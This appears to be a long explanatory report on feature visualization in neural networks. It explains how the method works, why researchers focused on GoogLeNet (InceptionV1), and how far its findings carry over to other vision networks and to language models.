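# GoogLeNet in feature visualization research, and whether its findings hold for other networks

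## What are feature visualization and GoogLeNet?

Feature visualization is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, and a program adjusts an artificial image, step by step, until that part responds strongly. The finished image is evidence of what the part detects. If the program keeps producing wheels, for example, the part probably has something to do with wheels. Most of the best-known images of this kind come from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), an image classifier that a team largely from Google built in 2014. How far the findings from those images apply to other networks is a separate issue that involves several questions.

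### Units and activations

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, passes it through a series of layers and outputs a score for each category. In a convolutional network such as GoogLeNet, most layers consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the layer's input and computes a weighted sum at each position. The layer then sets negative sums to zero. One filter's results across all positions form a grid called a channel. Each number in a channel is an activation, which is high where the input matches the filter's pattern.

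In this report, a unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron of a layer without spatial positions. Much of the literature uses "neuron" for both, which can be confusing because a neuron in a convolutional layer is, strictly, a single position within a channel. For example, GoogLeNet's layer mixed3a has 256 channels of 28 × 28 positions each, so it has 256 units but 200,704 neurons.

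### The optimization problem

The basic idea dates from 2009, when Erhan, Bengio and others introduced it under the name activation maximization. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the standard statement. Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives the image x. The task is to find

x̂ = arg maxₓ [ f(x) − R(x) ]

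where R(x) is a regularizer, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used one of the simplest, a constant times the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme colours. Some restraint of this kind is necessary, since unconstrained optimization tends to end in high-frequency noise that excites the unit and looks like nothing.

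No formula yields x̂ directly, so the program climbs towards it:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂f/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x

The first derivative gives the change to each pixel that would raise the activation. The second gives the change that would raise the penalty, so it has a minus sign. The two ε's set the step sizes. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the image changes. The optimization can end at a local maximum, and a different starting image may lead to a different picture, though in practice the results often look alike.

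*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives its full settings for GoogLeNet. The program starts from random noise. At each step it randomly shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. It then runs the result through the network, measures the activation, computes the gradient and uses it to update the image with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the size of each step. The picture is finished after 2,560 steps. The settings include no explicit R(x). Instead, the random movements suppress patterns that depend on exact pixel alignment, and the program uses a different parameterization, storing the image as Fourier coefficients rather than pixels.

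Instead of synthesizing an image, researchers can search a dataset for photographs that activate the unit, called natural exemplars. But if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, one cannot tell from the photograph alone whether the bird or the branch caused the response. Everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the activation or because the regularizer favoured it. However, optimization usually produces one extreme example, while a dataset offers examples that activate the unit to varying degrees, from weakly to strongly.

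### What the program maximizes

The objective f(x) can be the activation at one position in a channel (a neuron objective) or the activations across the channel's whole grid (a channel objective). *Feature Visualization* used the channel objective for most of its images. The two objectives can produce quite different images. In an early layer, each position covers only a small patch of the picture, so the channel objective fills the image with tiles of one texture. For the middle layer mixed4c, the appendix to *Feature Visualization* often recommends the neuron objective because the patterns there have become complex.

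A layer objective sums the squares of all activations in a layer, which favours anything that excites the layer as a whole. This is the objective behind the DeepDream pictures, with their eyes and animal faces growing out of clouds. A class objective, finally, takes the network's output for one category, and here there is a further choice between the raw score, called a logit, and the probability that the network computes from it:

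pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of category k, and the sum runs over all categories. Suppose there are three categories, with logits 2, 0 and 0. The first category has a probability of about 79 per cent. If the other two logits fall to −3, that probability rises to about 99 per cent, although the evidence for the first category has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximized the logit. They also tried maximizing the probability and found the pictures unimpressive.

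*Feature Visualization* also reports better images from logits than from probabilities, but its explanation is more tentative: the probability may simply be harder to optimize. Nguyen and colleagues still see a case for using the probability. An image that maximizes the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" too, because the two antelopes look similar, so it may miss what is distinctive about the hartebeest unit. If one network's images are made with logits and another's with probabilities, differences between the images may not reflect differences between the networks.

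### GoogLeNet

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet, a network designed for the 2014 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. GoogLeNet has 22 layers with weights and one-twelfth as many parameters as the network that won in 2012.

GoogLeNet is built from Inception modules. Most earlier networks used a single filter size in each layer, but an Inception module passes its input through four parallel branches. One applies 1×1 filters, which only recombine the channels at a single position. Two others apply 3×3 and 5×5 filters. The last takes the maximum over each 3×3 neighbourhood (called pooling) and then applies 1×1 filters. The module stacks the channels from all four branches into one output. Szegedy and colleagues say they chose these filter sizes more for convenience than from necessity.

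Large filters need many weights, so GoogLeNet uses 1×1 filters to reduce the number of channels before applying the 3×3 and 5×5 filters. For example, the input to mixed3a has 192 channels. Computing 32 channels directly from it with 5×5 filters would take 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. GoogLeNet first reduces the 192 channels to 16, and the two steps together take 15,872 weights, about a tenth as many.

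These reductions are easy to miscount as output units. For this module, the original paper's table lists 64, 96, 128, 16, 32 and 32 in one row, but the 96 and the 16 are reductions inside a branch and aren't part of the output. The other four numbers add up to 256 (64 + 128 + 32 + 32), which matches the output size of 28 × 28 × 256 in the same row.

GoogLeNet begins with three ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine Inception modules, an averaging step and a final layer that produces the 1,000 scores. Visualization researchers label the convolutional layers conv2d0 to conv2d2 and the modules mixed3a to mixed5b, so mixed4e:55 means unit 55 of module mixed4e. The table below gives the number of channels from each branch and summarizes how the appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes the optimized images.

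| Module | Grid | 1×1 | 3×3 | 5×5 | Pooling | Units | Optimized images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 64 | 128 | 32 | 32 | 256 | Simple textures |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 128 | 192 | 96 | 64 | 480 | More complex textures, still local |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 192 | 208 | 48 | 64 | 512 | Complex patterns, some parts of objects |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 160 | 224 | 64 | 64 | 512 | Parts of objects, with more context |
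| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 128 | 256 | 64 | 64 | 512 | Wheels, palm trees, houses |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 112 | 288 | 64 | 64 | 528 | Particular snouts; some unrelated mixtures |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 | Particular animals; more mixtures |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 | Specific subjects, harder to read |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 384 | 384 | 128 | 128 | 1,024 | Mostly collages without clear meaning |

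The nine modules have 5,488 output units between them.

### The other networks

AlexNet, the 2012 winner, is older and simpler. It has a single path of five convolutional layers, starting with large 11×11 filters, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied a close variant called CaffeNet, whose first two fully connected layers have 4,096 neurons each.

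VGG, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, was entered in the same competition as GoogLeNet. It is also a single path, but it uses small 3×3 filters throughout and has 16 to 19 layers with weights. It has no parallel branches, so every unit in a convolutional layer comes from a filter of the same size.

Residual networks, or ResNets, add a shortcut around each block of layers. The layers compute a function F of the block's input x, and the block outputs x + F(x), so the layers only have to learn a correction to x. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used these shortcuts to train networks of up to 152 layers. An Inception module puts the outputs of its branches in separate channels, whereas a residual block adds F(x) to the channels that already hold x.

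The vision transformer differs most from GoogLeNet. The version in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and uses attention, an operation that lets each patch draw on information from every other patch. It has no sliding filters after the patches enter the network, so it has no channels in the original sense. Researchers who want a counterpart usually take the number at one fixed position in every patch's list.

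### Features, circuits and superposition

Individual units may not be the right objects of study. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) starts from features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. It corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. A single unit is the simplest case. Feature visualization also works on directions. When *Feature Visualization* added a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit and maximized the sum, the result was a black-and-white mosaic.

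A circuit is a set of features, and the weights connecting them, that together perform an identifiable computation. For example, one unit in layer mixed4c detects cars, and its weights make it respond more strongly to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom.

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things, so no single description of this kind fits them. The standard example is mixed4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a property that these share and concluded that there was none.

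Their explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over units it shares with other features. A layer with n units can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but it can have vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, a later layer can tell them apart even when they share units.

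A sparse autoencoder is a small model meant to undo this mixture. It learns to approximate a layer's activations a as a sum, a ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions from a large learned set and nearly all of the s's are zero for any given image. Researchers hope that each direction then represents one feature. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to GoogLeNet's early layers, with eight learned directions for every unit in mixed3a and mixed3b.

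Universality, the last term, is the hypothesis that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Saying that feature visualization "works on other networks too" can mean that it produces pictures for them, that those pictures explain their units as well as GoogLeNet's pictures explain its units, or that the other networks contain the same features and circuits as GoogLeNet. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

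Running the program requires little more than a derivative of the activation with respect to the image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applied one procedure to three convolutional networks (MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2) and a vision transformer. All four gave recognizable spots for the ladybird category and orange-and-black wings for the monarch butterfly, but the transformer's images looked more abstract and diffuse, without clear boundaries. This comparison was made by eye, so the finding is modest, but it shows that a method can run on two networks without giving equally clear pictures. Clarity also varies within GoogLeNet. The program runs equally well on layers mixed4c and mixed5b, but the images it produces for mixed5b are mostly collages.

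A clear image does not by itself explain what a unit detects. The simple optimized image for mixed4a:143 has two eyes and downward curves, so a viewer might well conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. But when the program had to make several images that differed from one another, they pointed to fur texture instead. The dataset examples broadly agreed, and included a spoon of roughly the right colour and texture. A fair test of an image as an explanation would therefore be whether people who have seen it can predict what else activates the unit.

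The same features can also exist in a network without showing up in pictures of its units. GoogLeNet has a car detector in mixed4c but no pure car unit in the next layer, where the car feature is spread across several units that mostly detect dogs. Another network could in principle contain every feature found in GoogLeNet but spread all of them across units in this way, which would make pictures of its individual units hard to interpret.

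A network's units could also be interpretable without matching GoogLeNet's. GoogLeNet has many dog detectors because ImageNet's categories include over a hundred dog breeds. Dog detectors would be useless in a network trained only on satellite photographs, but its units might be easy to recognize as detectors of roads and roofs.

Researchers can also look for shared features without optimized images. To show that certain units in mixed3b detect curves, Olah and colleagues also drew artificial curves at many angles, rotated photographs until one unit stopped responding and its neighbour started, and examined the weights. Anyone can repeat these tests on another network. Showing that two networks share a circuit is harder, because it requires finding matching features over several layers of both networks and then the same pattern of weights between them. By 2020 Olah and colleagues had found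 curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG and a residual network, but they had not made that comparison systematically, and they called their evidence for universality "anecdotal".

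## Why did researchers concentrate on GoogLeNet?

Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, was an intern at Google when he began making images from GoogLeNet in 2015. He and a small, changing group of collaborators returned to the network in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020, each time with more code, finished images and knowledge of its units. They gave no reason for choosing it until 2018, so part of the explanation is inference.

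### DeepDream (2015)

In *Inceptionism*, a June 2015 post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described two ways of getting pictures out of a trained classifier. The first starts from noise and adjusts it towards a category such as "banana", while requiring neighbouring pixels to resemble each other as they do in photographs. They thought this could expose mistakes in what a network had learned. For example, one network's images of dumbbells always included a muscular arm, perhaps because it had never been trained on a photograph of a dumbbell without one.

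The second way starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever a chosen layer already detects in it. If part of a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each step makes it look more like one. Mordvintsev and colleagues called this "Inceptionism" after the network's architecture, but they didn't explain why they had used that architecture. They may have used it because it was Google's own and had won the ImageNet classification task the year before.

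Two weeks later, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released their code and noted in the announcement, *DeepDream*, that users could plug in other trained networks. The notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, loads a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet and amplifies the layer now usually labelled mixed4c. It also recommends a GoogLeNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, which had produced many of the pictures in the original post. Users could switch networks by changing a few lines, but anyone who ran the notebook unchanged was using GoogLeNet.

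The notebook already shifts the image at random before each step, and the 2017 settings for GoogLeNet still include this shift. Other people also began using the network quickly. The history of the method in *Feature Visualization* includes Øygard's 2015 project "Visualizing GoogLeNet Classes".

### A catalogue of units (2017)

*Feature Visualization* turned from whole layers to individual units, building on earlier work by Mordvintsev. All its experiments used code he had written, some of it already public. Its use of Fourier coefficients also grew out of his finding that evening out the frequencies in the gradient greatly improved the images.

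The article gives no reason for using GoogLeNet. Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* describes it only as "a strong vision model".

The most useful part of *Feature Visualization* for later researchers was probably the appendix, in which Ludwig Schubert published images for every channel of the nine Inception modules. Researchers could look up what a channel might detect instead of generating the images themselves. At 2,560 optimization steps per image, making one image for each of the 5,488 channels takes about 14 million steps. *Feature Visualization* recommends mixed4c as the best place to start exploring the appendix.

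### Lucid and the activation atlas (2018–2019)

The next study, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), needed such a catalogue. It introduced the "semantic dictionary", which lists the most active units in a layer at one position in a photograph and shows each unit's optimized image next to its activation. The reader sees a picture of a floppy ear instead of just a number such as "unit 538". This works only if someone has already made an image for every unit in the layer.

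The authors combined these images with attribution, an estimate of how much each unit contributes to the network's answer. If aᵢ is the activation of unit i and zₖ is the logit of category k, they used

contribution of unit i to category k ≈ aᵢ · ∂zₖ/∂aᵢ

Suppose a unit that detects floppy ears has an activation of 5, and each small increase in that activation raises the "Labrador retriever" logit by 0.2 times the increase. The unit's estimated contribution to the logit is then 5 × 0.2 = 1. This estimate is approximate because it treats the later layers as linear.

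Researchers evidently had some reason other than convenience to keep using GoogLeNet. Its pooling steps put noise and checkerboard patterns into the gradients, and researchers had to change how they calculated the gradients to keep the noise from dominating their displays.

Google released a software library called Lucid with the article. In a post with the same title as the article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) introduced Lucid, which builds on their DeepDream work, and notebooks that run in a web browser without installation. Lucid separates the objective, the parameterization and the random movements of the image, so a researcher can change one without changing the others. Its beginner's tutorial uses GoogLeNet throughout and makes an image of mixed4a:476 with one short command.

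Another Lucid notebook, for semantic dictionaries, includes ready-made image grids for GoogLeNet's layers from mixed3a to mixed5a. According to the notebook, the grids are supplied because making them takes a few hours on a GPU, the type of processor that runs most neural networks. Users could apply the notebook to another network, but they had to make the grids themselves. By version 0.3, Lucid offered the same commands for 27 vision models. From then on, the code gave GoogLeNet little advantage, but the ready-made images still gave it one.

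In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) used these methods to map whole layers. They were concerned that a catalogue of single units may miss the combinations that matter, because networks rarely use units in isolation. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations of all the units in a layer at one random position in each photograph. For mixed4c, that gives a million lists of 512 numbers. The UMAP algorithm then arranged the lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together. They laid a grid over the map, averaged the lists in each cell and made an optimized image for each average. In the map for mixed4c, animal heads lie in one area, with fur, legs, ground and water below them in that order.

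The atlas led to testable predictions. It suggested that GoogLeNet used the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". They tried ten patches of this kind on 1,000 photographs each, and the answer changed to the intended category about two times in five.

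Carter and Armstrong's group tested the patches on only one network. They acknowledged that it is hard to learn anything by comparing atlases of two slightly different models side by side. UMAP's layout also depends on its settings, and similar features end up in unrelated places even in atlases of two layers of the same network. Researchers learned a good deal about GoogLeNet from the atlas, but it gave them no easy way to check whether the findings held for other networks.

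### Circuits and OpenAI Microscope (2020)

By March 2020 several of these researchers were working at OpenAI. They took the network with them. The journal Distill opened a series of short articles called the Circuits thread, whose organizers proposed to go through GoogLeNet neuron by neuron and work out what each one does and how they connect. They estimated that it has around 10,000 neurons, which they considered a large number but within reach of a group effort. (The figure is well above the 5,488 output units of the nine modules, so it presumably includes other layers.)

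The organizers invited outsiders to contribute and set up a public discussion channel. Such collaboration practically requires everyone to study the same network. If one person works out which units detect wheels, another can use that result to explain a car detector, but only if both are studying the same trained weights.

OpenAI made this easier the following month by launching *Microscope*, a website that shows images for every significant layer and neuron of several vision networks and gives each unit its own web address. OpenAI gives the example of a claim that the car detector mixed4c:447 combines a wheel detector, mixed4b:373, with a window detector, mixed4b:237. Readers who doubt the claim can look at the pages for all three units. According to OpenAI, Microscope cut the time needed to inspect a unit from minutes to seconds. The company's researchers considered that speed essential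 to one of their discoveries, a family of units that respond where fine detail changes to coarse.

Microscope also addressed a confusion over names. OpenAI mentions five versions of InceptionV1 in circulation. If someone retrains the same architecture from a different random start, there is no reason to expect unit 55 of a layer to detect the same thing. A label such as mixed4e:55 is therefore meaningful only for one set of weights, and researchers who all say they study GoogLeNet may be looking at different units.

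### What the researchers gave as reasons

The clearest reason comes from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which uses GoogLeNet "because its neurons seem unusually semantically meaningful", though the team was still investigating why. The notebook for semantic dictionaries repeats the claim and the admission that the team could not explain it.

The authors had some evidence for "meaningful", though they also reported many GoogLeNet units without a clean meaning. They made their images without a learned model of natural photographs, so the content of an image had to come from the unit. They also looked at photographs that activated units to different degrees, and made sets of deliberately varied images. But "unusually" is a comparison with other networks, and all the checks they describe concern GoogLeNet.

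Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, point out that researchers developed the design and settings of feature visualization mainly on the original GoogLeNet. If so, GoogLeNet's units may have looked unusually clear partly because the method suited them. The group had also been using GoogLeNet for almost three years before anyone gave the clarity of its units as a reason, so this reason explains why they stayed with the network better than why they started.

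The Circuits organizers' point about size rules out very large networks, but it does little to explain why researchers chose GoogLeNet in particular. CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, is of similar size by this measure, since two of its layers together have 8,192 neurons.

OpenAI justified limiting Microscope to a few networks by analogy with biology, where many researchers study the same few "model organisms" in detail. This is a good argument for having a standard network, but it would have supported VGG equally well if the early studies had used it.

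### What else probably mattered

The researchers themselves seem to have mattered more than their shared employer. Both GoogLeNet and the work from 2015 to 2018 came from Google, but the concentration continued after the move to OpenAI. Olah was an author of all the main studies from 2015 to 2019 and of *Zoom In*, and he contributed to Microscope. Schubert and Carter also worked on several of these projects.

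Having finished images probably mattered too, partly because it saved computing time. A few hours on a GPU would not have deterred Google or OpenAI, but it might have deterred a student, and OpenAI says that visualizing networks systematically can take hundreds of GPU hours, which is one reason it published Microscope. The researchers' own time was probably a bigger reason to stay with GoogLeNet. To study a circuit, a researcher has to know what many units in neighbouring layers detect. By 2020 this group had spent years learning that for GoogLeNet, and they would have had to start again on a new network.

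The other likely reason is that researchers could check a new result about GoogLeNet against published images, unit numbers and earlier descriptions. OpenAI gives a similar reason for building its Microscope collection. The Next Web (2020) quotes Microscope's website as saying that its main value lies in shared material for comparing these models over a long period. However, that reason applies to every network in the collection, not specifically to GoogLeNet.

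### Research on other networks

Researchers also studied other networks. The method is five years older than GoogLeNet, so the first studies, including the one by Simonyan and colleagues, used other networks. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* used CaffeNet in 2016, when GoogLeNet was already available. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also draws on visualization research by Zeiler and Fergus and by Yosinski and colleagues, which came out before the 2017 catalogue.

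Microscope covered eight or nine networks at its launch. OpenAI's announcement gives both numbers, and press reports are split between them. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* counts nine, including AlexNet, GoogLeNet and a version of ResNet. The Circuits thread also covered networks other than GoogLeNet. One of its articles examines a pattern in the final-layer weights of several common vision models.

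Researchers studied GoogLeNet in more depth than other networks. Feature visualization images existed for many networks, but this group tried to describe GoogLeNet unit by unit and then trace the weights between the units. More recent work does not focus on GoogLeNet in the same way. Zhu and Cangelosi's 2025 comparison of four networks leaves it out, although it includes a later Inception model.

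### How the critics kept the focus on GoogLeNet

For years, researchers judged optimized images mainly by looking at them. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, they did not test whether the images help people understand units until the method had matured. Two studies of GoogLeNet, the first led by Borowski and the second by Zimmermann, found that the images did help, but no more than natural exemplars.

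GoogLeNet was a sensible choice for testing a published method because the method's developers had chosen the settings for that network. If the critics had found the images unhelpful on a different network, a defender could have blamed unsuitable settings. That defense is much weaker for GoogLeNet, so a disappointing result there counts heavily against the method. An encouraging result would have been much weaker evidence about other networks, where nobody had put the same effort into the settings.

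The drawback was that two more studies examined a network that researchers already knew better than any other. When Zimmermann and colleagues extended the experiment to nine networks in 2023, they couldn't simply reuse the established settings. To avoid favouring any one network, they had to devise a procedure for choosing the number of steps and the strength of the term that makes images differ from one another. For GoogLeNet, they drew units only from the last layer of each Inception module, because the earlier experiments had done so.

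Much of the original software is now out of use. Google's *deepdream* repository became read-only in December 2023, and Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists Lucid as archived, with its last update in February 2023. But researchers still use the network. Gorton, for example, used GoogLeNet in 2024 to test sparse autoencoders on an image classifier.

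## Should feature visualization work on any network?

Zimmermann and colleagues write that in principle feature visualization should work on any architecture. They don't argue for this at length, probably because the reason seems obvious: the program needs only a gradient, and nearly every trained network can supply one. However, if "work" means that the images explain a network's units, a gradient is not enough. The claim then rests on three assumptions:

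- The unit's activation is differentiable with respect to the input, so the program can calculate how to change the image.
- The optimizer finds inputs that activate the unit strongly.
- Those inputs reveal what the unit detects.

For image networks, differentiability is the safest of these, because training already relies on the same kind of calculation. But it guarantees only that the program runs. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, start from a random image and maximize CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output without a regularizer. CaffeNet classifies the finished image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency noise. The optimizer found an input that strongly activates the unit, but the image tells a viewer almost nothing about what the unit detects in photographs.

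### When the input is text

Feature visualization changes pixels by small amounts, which isn't possible with words. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and convert each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model's activations are differentiable with respect to those numbers, so a program can compute a gradient, but following it usually leads to an embedding that belongs to no token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, point out that replacing the result with the nearest real token can leave the activation low. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, reports only partial success for early workarounds, and only on smaller language models.

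Thompson's group uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. The search starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each. At every position, the gradient gives an estimate of how much each possible token would improve the prompt, and the program keeps the best 512. It then makes 32 variants of each prompt, with one token replaced in each variant, and runs them all through the model. The best variants become the next eight prompts, and the program repeats the process 300 times. It scores a prompt t by

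L(t) = f(t) − λ · C(t)

where f(t) is the activation and C(t) is the average cross-entropy, which is high when the model finds the text unlikely. Without the second term, the prompts turn into gibberish. Each of the eight prompts has its own λ, from 0.1 to 10, so the researcher can choose afterwards between readable text and a strong activation.

On Pythia-12B, an open language model, this search found a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". It also found triggers that a dataset search would probably miss, including the misspelling "exmaple", and reached higher activations than any passage in a sample of 500 million tokens. But the result depended heavily on the starting point. In 60 runs on this neuron, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Many prompts that have nothing to do with examples also produce activations below about 5, so a run that peaks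 in that range could suggest the wrong meaning.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested how well the gradient ranks replacement tokens, using directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Improvements were spread almost evenly over the tokens they sampled, whereas a good ranking would have put most of them at the top. The largest improvements did come disproportionately from the top. Repeated runs from the same prompt also ended at different activations, with a median spread equal to 20 per cent of the strongest dataset example's activation. Their own method, which begins with a search that uses no gradient, beat the standard gradient-guided search on 70 per cent of 486 directions. Both methods had access to the gradient, so the difference came from how they searched.

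They also found that strongly activating prompts were usually informative. Three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts for 60 directions, and prompts with higher activations tended to show the direction's pattern more clearly (a correlation of 0.645). Penalizing unlikely text made no noticeable difference to the ratings. In the bell pepper example, by contrast, a strong input without a regularizer was useless. The raters had already seen an explanation and dataset examples for each direction, though, so they were checking for a known pattern rather than discovering one.

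### Why image gradients are noisy

Gradient ascent on images avoids the problem of tokens, but it can produce noise. *Feature Visualization* doesn't fully explain why the noise forms, but it attributes an important part of it to pooling and to strided convolutions, in which a filter moves more than one pixel at a time.

A filter three pixels wide that moves along a row two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. The gradient at a pixel sums the contributions from every filter position that covers it, so pixels 3 and 5 receive twice as many contributions as their neighbours. In two dimensions the difference is up to fourfold, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern unrelated to the picture.

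*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) shows that this uneven overlap occurs whenever the filter's width is not a multiple of the stride. Training could in principle produce weights that compensate for it, but the paper reports that even networks built to generate images struggle to learn them.

GoogLeNet has the problem from its first layer, where 7×7 filters move two pixels at a time. Along a row, a pixel lies under either three or four filter positions. In two dimensions, some pixels therefore receive 16 contributions and others only 9.

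Pooling adds a less regular kind of noise. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so the gradient flows back through that value alone. A small change to the image can change which value is largest, which moves the gradient to a different position. Odena and colleagues believe this explains the disorganized high-frequency patterns they saw alongside the checkerboards.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) reports that most modern vision models have checkerboard artifacts in their gradients, so GoogLeNet is not unusual. But the pattern depends on the architecture. For example, VGG's filters move one pixel at a time and its pooling neighbourhoods don't overlap, so it lacks the uneven overlap, although its pooling still adds noise. A remedy strong enough for one network may be too weak or unnecessarily strong for another.

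### The 2017 recipe

*Feature Visualization* deals with the noise by changing both what the program stores and what the network sees. The Fourier coefficients that the program stores describe the image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves produce broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves produce fine detail. Each of the 2,560 steps then goes as follows:

1. The program scales the stored coefficients so that the high frequencies count for less, and adds up the waves to make an image.
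2. It converts the image from a set of decorrelated colours to red, green and blue.
3. It pads the image by 16 pixels, applies the random shifts, rescaling and rotation, and crops the padding.
4. It runs the result through the network and measures the activation.
5. It calculates the gradient back through all these operations to the stored coefficients, and updates them using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05.

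The random movements work because a wheel excites a wheel detector almost anywhere in the image, while a noise pattern may excite the detector only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid of filters. The movements also shift the checkerboard in the gradient to different parts of the image. Odena's group made DeepDream pictures with the network in a fixed position and in a new position at each step, and the artifacts were much milder when the position changed.

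The scaling of the frequencies is less intuitive, because it changes the outcome without changing the objective. Suppose the image contains just two waves, with frequencies 1 and 8. The gradient with respect to the amplitude is 1 for the broad wave and 4 for the fine wave, and both gradients stay constant. The program uses plain gradient ascent from zero, with step sizes that add up to 1. It can either adjust each amplitude directly or store a number u for each wave and set

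amplitude = u / frequency

| | Frequency 1 | Frequency 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient with respect to the amplitude | 1 | 4 |
| Final amplitude, direct ascent | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient with respect to u | 1 | 4 / 8 = 0.5 |
| Final u | 1 | 0.5 |
| Final amplitude, ascent in u | 1 | 0.5 / 8 = 0.0625 |

With direct ascent, the fine wave ends up four times as strong as the broad one. With ascent in u, it ends up only a sixteenth as strong, because its higher frequency reduces the result twice. A change in u has only an eighth of the effect on the fine wave's amplitude, so ascent changes u less, and the program applies the same factor of an eighth when it converts u back into an amplitude.

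The actual recipe uses Adam, which takes steps of roughly the same size for coefficients with large and small gradients. In this example, both values of u would grow at about the same rate, and the fine wave would end up with an eighth of the broad wave's strength. The scaling still favours broad patterns, but by a different amount.

Decorrelating the colours works in a similar way. In photographs, red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together. *Feature Visualization* measures this correlation in the training set and factors the colours' covariance matrix as C = L·Lᵀ, a Cholesky decomposition. The program stores uncorrelated values v and computes the colour as L·v. Plain gradient ascent on v therefore changes the colour in proportion to C·g, where g is the gradient with respect to the colour.

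Suppose there are only two colours, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A gradient of (1, 1), which brightens both colours, changes each by 1.9, while a gradient of (1, −1), which brightens one and darkens the other, changes each by only 0.1. The optimizer can still make garish colour contrasts, but only slowly.

In the same way, the fine wave in the frequency example would reach an amplitude of 4 once the step sizes added up to 64. *Feature Visualization* therefore leaves open whether the new coordinates only speed up the useful part of the optimization or also act as a regularizer. Plain ascent seems to keep improving if it runs for exponentially more steps, which suggests that it is only slow. However, the new coordinates appear to reduce high-frequency patterns even when all the other regularizers are off. The distinction matters less for a program that stops after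 2,560 steps, because a pattern that grows slowly enough will hardly appear in the picture. The coordinates can also affect which local maximum the program reaches.

Style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another image, offers some evidence that changing how the image is optimized can help with other architectures. Like feature visualization, it optimizes an image through a trained network, and almost everyone used versions of VGG because other networks gave poor results. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* got attractive results from a network that had not produced them before by optimizing scaled Fourier coefficients instead of pixels. This was only one network, and the results were judged by eye, but they suggest that a method can seem to depend on one architecture when the obstacle is the optimization.

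### Settings tuned on GoogLeNet

When Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine networks, the settings tuned on GoogLeNet did not carry over well. The best values depended on the network and on where the unit was, and in extreme cases they differed between two units in the same layer. (The study's first authors judged by eye which values were best.)

They adjusted the number of steps and the weight of the term that makes images differ, called the diversity term. In the version that *Feature Visualization* describes, the program maximizes

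Σₐ f(xₐ) − w · Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b)

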